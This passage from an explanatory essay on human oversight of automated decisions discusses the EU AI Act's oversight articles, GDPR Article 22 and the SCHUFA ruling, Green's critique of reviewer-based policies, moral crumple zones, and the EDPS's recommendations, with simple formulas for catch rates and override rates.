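Supervision helped with four of the five. Participants nearly always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked them to, and they tended to abandon a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Abandoning a task is safe in an experiment, where it has no consequences, but a person who needs to book a flight might be less willing to give up.

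The participants also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised the agent, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said they "did not even see other ones". Another wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let the user decide.

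## Laws that require a human reviewer

Employers, lenders and public authorities cannot always choose freely how closely to supervise an algorithm, because their legal duties often depend on whether a person took part in a decision. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make or use certain AI systems must arrange for people to oversee those systems. Under data protection law, a person's involvement can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

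### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the provision updated to July 2026, mostly concerns the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

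Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example: a recruiter whose software ranks CVs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | She knows that it often misreads foreign degrees |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that a high score may sway her |
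| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She interviews someone it ranked last |
| (e) | Stop the system safely | She halts a batch of automatic rejections |

Clause (b) mentions automation bias but requires only awareness of it, and awareness had small and unreliable effects in experiments. Clause (a) may be as hard to satisfy, since most people in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the AI was getting worse. Article 14 doesn't mention algorithm aversion.

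It also doesn't say what share of errors reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A provider could claim to satisfy clause (d) with an override button that opens a long form. A regulator might reply that paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight, but would then have to decide how many errors reviewers must catch for oversight to be effective.

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act that requires people to approve each output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver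 could remove the rule where people need it most, because a false match in some of these fields can lead to an arrest.

To see how much a second person adds, let c be the first person's catch rate and m the share of the first person's misses that the second one catches. Together they catch

c + (1 − c) × m

If c and m are both 60%, the two people catch 84% of false matches. If m is only 10% because the second person tends to agree with the first, they catch 64%. The act's explanatory text on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule would probably work better if the second person couldn't see the first one's answer. It also causes more correct matches to be rejected. Two people who each wrongly reject 5% of correct matches would together reject nearly 10% if their mistakes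 were unrelated.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer, the act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

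Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have. An authority could count time as part of the "necessary support", although deployers remain free to organise their own resources. If it does not, a company could appoint qualified staff with full authority to override and still give them a few seconds per case.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

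- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment, education, migration and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices

The original general date was 2 August 2026, as the law firm notes in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. People generally keep some protection under these exceptions, such as the right in contract and consent cases to ask for a human to intervene and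 to contest the decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which a bank could use by having an employee confirm every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score, and it gave her only general information about its method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made decisions.

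The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, borrowers would have had a gap in their protection, because the lender usually didn't know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty under Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

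An overall override rate can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants have a low score, and a bank refuses 97 of them. It also refuses 180 of the 900 applicants with a good score, for example because they have no steady income. The bank has departed from the score in 183 cases, or 18%, but only 3 of the 100 applicants with a low score got a loan.

The override rate is more informative where reviewers do not depart from the system in either direction. Green notes that EU guidance from 2018 and UK guidance from 2020 treat too much agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is solely automated. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives a possible example. An external audit found that Spanish police followed Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

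The police might have reached most of the same conclusions without Viogén. To find out, let d be the share of cases in which reviewers disagree with the system before they see its output, and o the override rate once they have seen it. The share of disagreements that disappear is

(d − o) / d

If officers working alone would have disagreed with Viogén in 30% of cases, an override rate of 5% means that five in six of those disagreements disappeared, compared with one in six if they would have disagreed in only 6% of cases. An organisation can estimate this rate of independent disagreement, d, by having staff record their own view before they see the algorithm's output in a sample of cases.

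A high result shows that the system influenced people, but it doesn't show that the system misled them, because the system may have been right. For Article 22, the influence matters more than the accuracy, because the article concerns who makes the decision and an accurate decision can still be solely automated.

Setting a minimum override rate in response would be a mistake. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and the regulator expects reviewers to override 5%. Even reviewers who catch all ten errors must then reject 40 correct outputs to reach 50, which leaves 40 errors instead of the ten there would have been without review.

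Some rules describe the reviewer's work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The act leaves further detail to ministers and the regulator.

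California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Washington State's law on facial recognition by public agencies requires "meaningful human review" by trained people with authority to alter the decision. A trained official who confirms 50 refusals in ten seconds might satisfy the wording of Washington's definition, but not California's, because she can't have analysed the outputs in that time.

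### Two objections to relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them into three groups.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
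| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override the wrong outputs |
| Requires "meaningful" involvement | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | There is no standard for telling whether involvement is meaningful |

The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents in the second group concern American risk assessments, which Green chose to study because they were controversial.

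Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Like Bainbridge, he points out that staff have to check a machine that supposedly does the job better than they do. He cites a study in which London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He also argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

That last step seems too general. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's data may well struggle to improve on its prediction, but checking can be easy when she has separate evidence or the error is visible. Beck's annotators caught most simple errors, such as swapped digits, and child-protection staff in Allegheny followed faulty scores less often than correct ones. Green mentions the Allegheny result but gives it little weight, and he relies heavily on online experiments with laypeople. In several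 of these, people with an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone but better than people without one, so whether oversight looks like a failure depends on what would replace it.

Green's second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at scores that may never change one.

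The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". Officials who argue this way can credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the employee when they don't.

This objection doesn't depend on the first. If a city uses facial recognition to track protesters, reviewers who correct every false match make the surveillance more effective and harder to oppose. But the objection's strength depends on what the government would have done without reviewers. Some governments might have dropped the algorithm, while others might have used it with no checks. Green's examples show officials citing oversight to defend their use of algorithms, but not how often oversight leads them to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people were somewhat more willing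 to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, which gives the objection a little support.

### Testing the oversight before adopting the system

Green wants to replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the system was. For the rest, he asks how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

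| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, the advance testing that Green demands would have two stages. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory experiments with laypeople, and then test the staff who would do the job. The agency would also need a plan to monitor overrides afterwards, including any racial differences, because people's responses can change over time, as they did among Kentucky's judges.

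Green also requires public approval, and points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. City departments there already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and must publish a report on its purpose and effects. Green suggests that state and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to public comments on it.

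These tests could reveal some failures before anyone is harmed. But staff who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will a year later, and an elected council can approve an unfair system. The proposal also holds algorithms to a higher standard than existing human decisions. An office whose caseworkers make many mistakes could continue without any comparable test while a better alternative waited for approval. Green says that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping the status quo, but his procedure doesn't require the agency to reform it.

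### What is the person there for?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue instead that lawmakers should state which role they want the person to play and then regulate the whole system so that she can play it. Her role might be to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or slow the process down. The EDPS quotes their warning that hybrid systems can produce "the worst of both worlds", for example if a slow reviewer delays a fast machine without correcting it.

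A person's role determines what they need. Someone who corrects errors needs evidence the machine lacks, and an emergency driver needs enough warning to take over. A reviewer who gives reasons must be able to find out what the machine based its output on. The term "human oversight" alone doesn't specify which of these a designer should provide. But organisations usually want one employee to play several roles, which can conflict. An employee who is also there to take responsibility may not override outputs she thinks are wrong because she fears blame.

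An organisation can also give someone the accountability role without admitting it. Elish calls the result a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had made mistakes, but they also had to take over suddenly in conditions they had not been trained for.

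Green describes a similar response to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where the police had relied on an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called the investigation sloppy, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The criticism had some basis, because an investigator who knows that nearly every match is wrong should look for other evidence. But the investigator didn't choose to buy the system, and the chief, who defended it, had power over its use.

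Operators and companies can also share responsibility. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators faulted her distraction and found that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Operators in a crumple zone can be at fault, but their visible mistakes can draw attention away from less visible ones made earlier.

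Johann Laux (2023) proposes to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or self-interested. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, where elections and courts limit people in power. According to the EDPS's summary, he sets out six principles:

1. Organisations justify in writing why they need the system.
2. Overseers serve limited terms or rotate.
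3. Several people or bodies share decisions about oversight.
4. Each overseeing institution has a narrow mandate.
5. People can challenge the oversight in court.
6. Organisations disclose how the oversight works and how well it did in tests.

Like Green's proposal, this puts duties on the institution as well as the reviewer. But rotation can remove experienced reviewers, who did best in the mammogram study. It makes more sense for auditors, who might grow too close to the people they check. Laux says his principles wouldn't guarantee risk-free AI. The EDPS adds that they may fail in an organisation with biased norms, since all its overseers could share the same bias.

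### How the EDPS's requests compare with the experiments

The EDPS's paper gives practical advice and does not interpret the law. Its recommendations cover the organisation, the screen and the person who operates the system, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Request | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| **Organisations** | |
| Give reviewers enough time | Nobody can read a file in a second, but bail judges with under five minutes still overrode 18% of recommendations |
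| Protect staff who override | Clerks' accounts and economic theory support this, but the experiments haven't tested it directly |
| Show trainees examples of failures | Seeing wrong suggestions first made no meaningful difference to Beck's annotators |
| **Screens** | |
| Show how confident the system is | A warning light and an accuracy figure raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points |
| Explain the output | No significant improvement on average |
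| Keep the display clear | Almost nobody in Ofcom's control group clicked a link for more information, so important evidence should be visible at once |
| **Operators** | |
| Choose people with expertise | Helped with mammograms, but even the best group missed over half of the wrong suggestions |
| Choose people with "fitting intentions" | European recruiters put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness |
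| **Ways of organising the review** | |
| Have reviewers answer first | Reduced overreliance in one experiment, but didn't help people overrule a failing AI in another |
| Add a second reviewer | Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same screen, did no better than individuals |

The advice on explanations is the hardest to follow, because the EDPS asks for explainable systems but also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among its "flawed assumptions". It cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. The EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations helped most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

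Simple explanations helped in one study and did harm in the other, perhaps because only some of them give the reader something to check. When software highlights the line of a contract that contains a missed deadline, the reviewer can read that line, but a claim such as "similar patients responded well" gives a doctor nothing to verify. A regulator that requires explanations should therefore ask whether people catch more errors with them.

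The EDPS also describes a form of planted error that is already in use. Software occasionally inserts a fictional threat, at an unpredictable moment, into the X-ray images that staff examine, then shows them whether they found it. Managers learn what share of the fake threats staff catch, and staff get feedback that recruiters and judges seldom receive. The method works well for weapons in luggage because a fake weapon looks much like a real one. It would be harder to invent a convincing family for a child-protection hotline, and staff might spend time on the fake case that a real child needed.

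The EDPS says that organisations that can check only a sample of decisions should check more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It points out that sampling often finds errors only after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample get no review.

The request for "fitting intentions" is the most questionable. The EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data. Many employees sent debt notices without proper review because management had set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS describes the employees' intentions as misaligned with protecting claimants, though it also blames the targets. Seeking better-motivated staff wouldn't have changed those targets, and it risks blaming a management failure on the employees' character.

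### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even if reviewers corrected no more errors than they introduced, there would be reasons to keep a person involved. One is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. A welfare recipient may know that a payment in her records was never hers, but software that only reads the records can't learn this from her. She needs a reviewer who can accept new evidence and change the result. The reviewer may also improve accuracy by using information the algorithm lacked.

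This is a reason to have a good appeal process, which is different from having someone confirm every output. Green objects that appeals burden people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. The EDPS wants organisations to explain decisions well enough for people to challenge them. That would help, but an authority could also contact people before it takes away a benefit or starts collecting a debt.

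Another reason to require a human reviewer is dignity. Green cites studies in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and the argument that treating someone as an individual requires human judgment. A judge who sends a man to prison can listen to him and explain the decision, even if a score would have predicted his behaviour better. But human review serves dignity only if the reviewer considers the case. A doctor who signs a refusal without opening the file treats the patient with no more respect than if software had decided alone, and her signature gives the false impression that somebody considered the case.

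Dignity must also be weighed against people's interest in a correct decision. In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, Reviewer B raised the number of errors from 50 to 60. Some of those affected might accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a human decide, but that risk would be hard to justify to the additional ten people who got a wrong decision. The dignity argument for human review is stronger where the decision involves moral judgment as well as prediction, as sentencing does, because there may be no single correct output for the algorithm to reproduce.

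The last reason is that someone should have to answer for the decision. A court can ask an official why she refused a claim, and can order her employer to reconsider it. Software can't take responsibility in this way. But the official can answer only for what she knew and controlled. If her manager chose the software and allowed her ten seconds per claim, he should be the one to explain why that was enough time.
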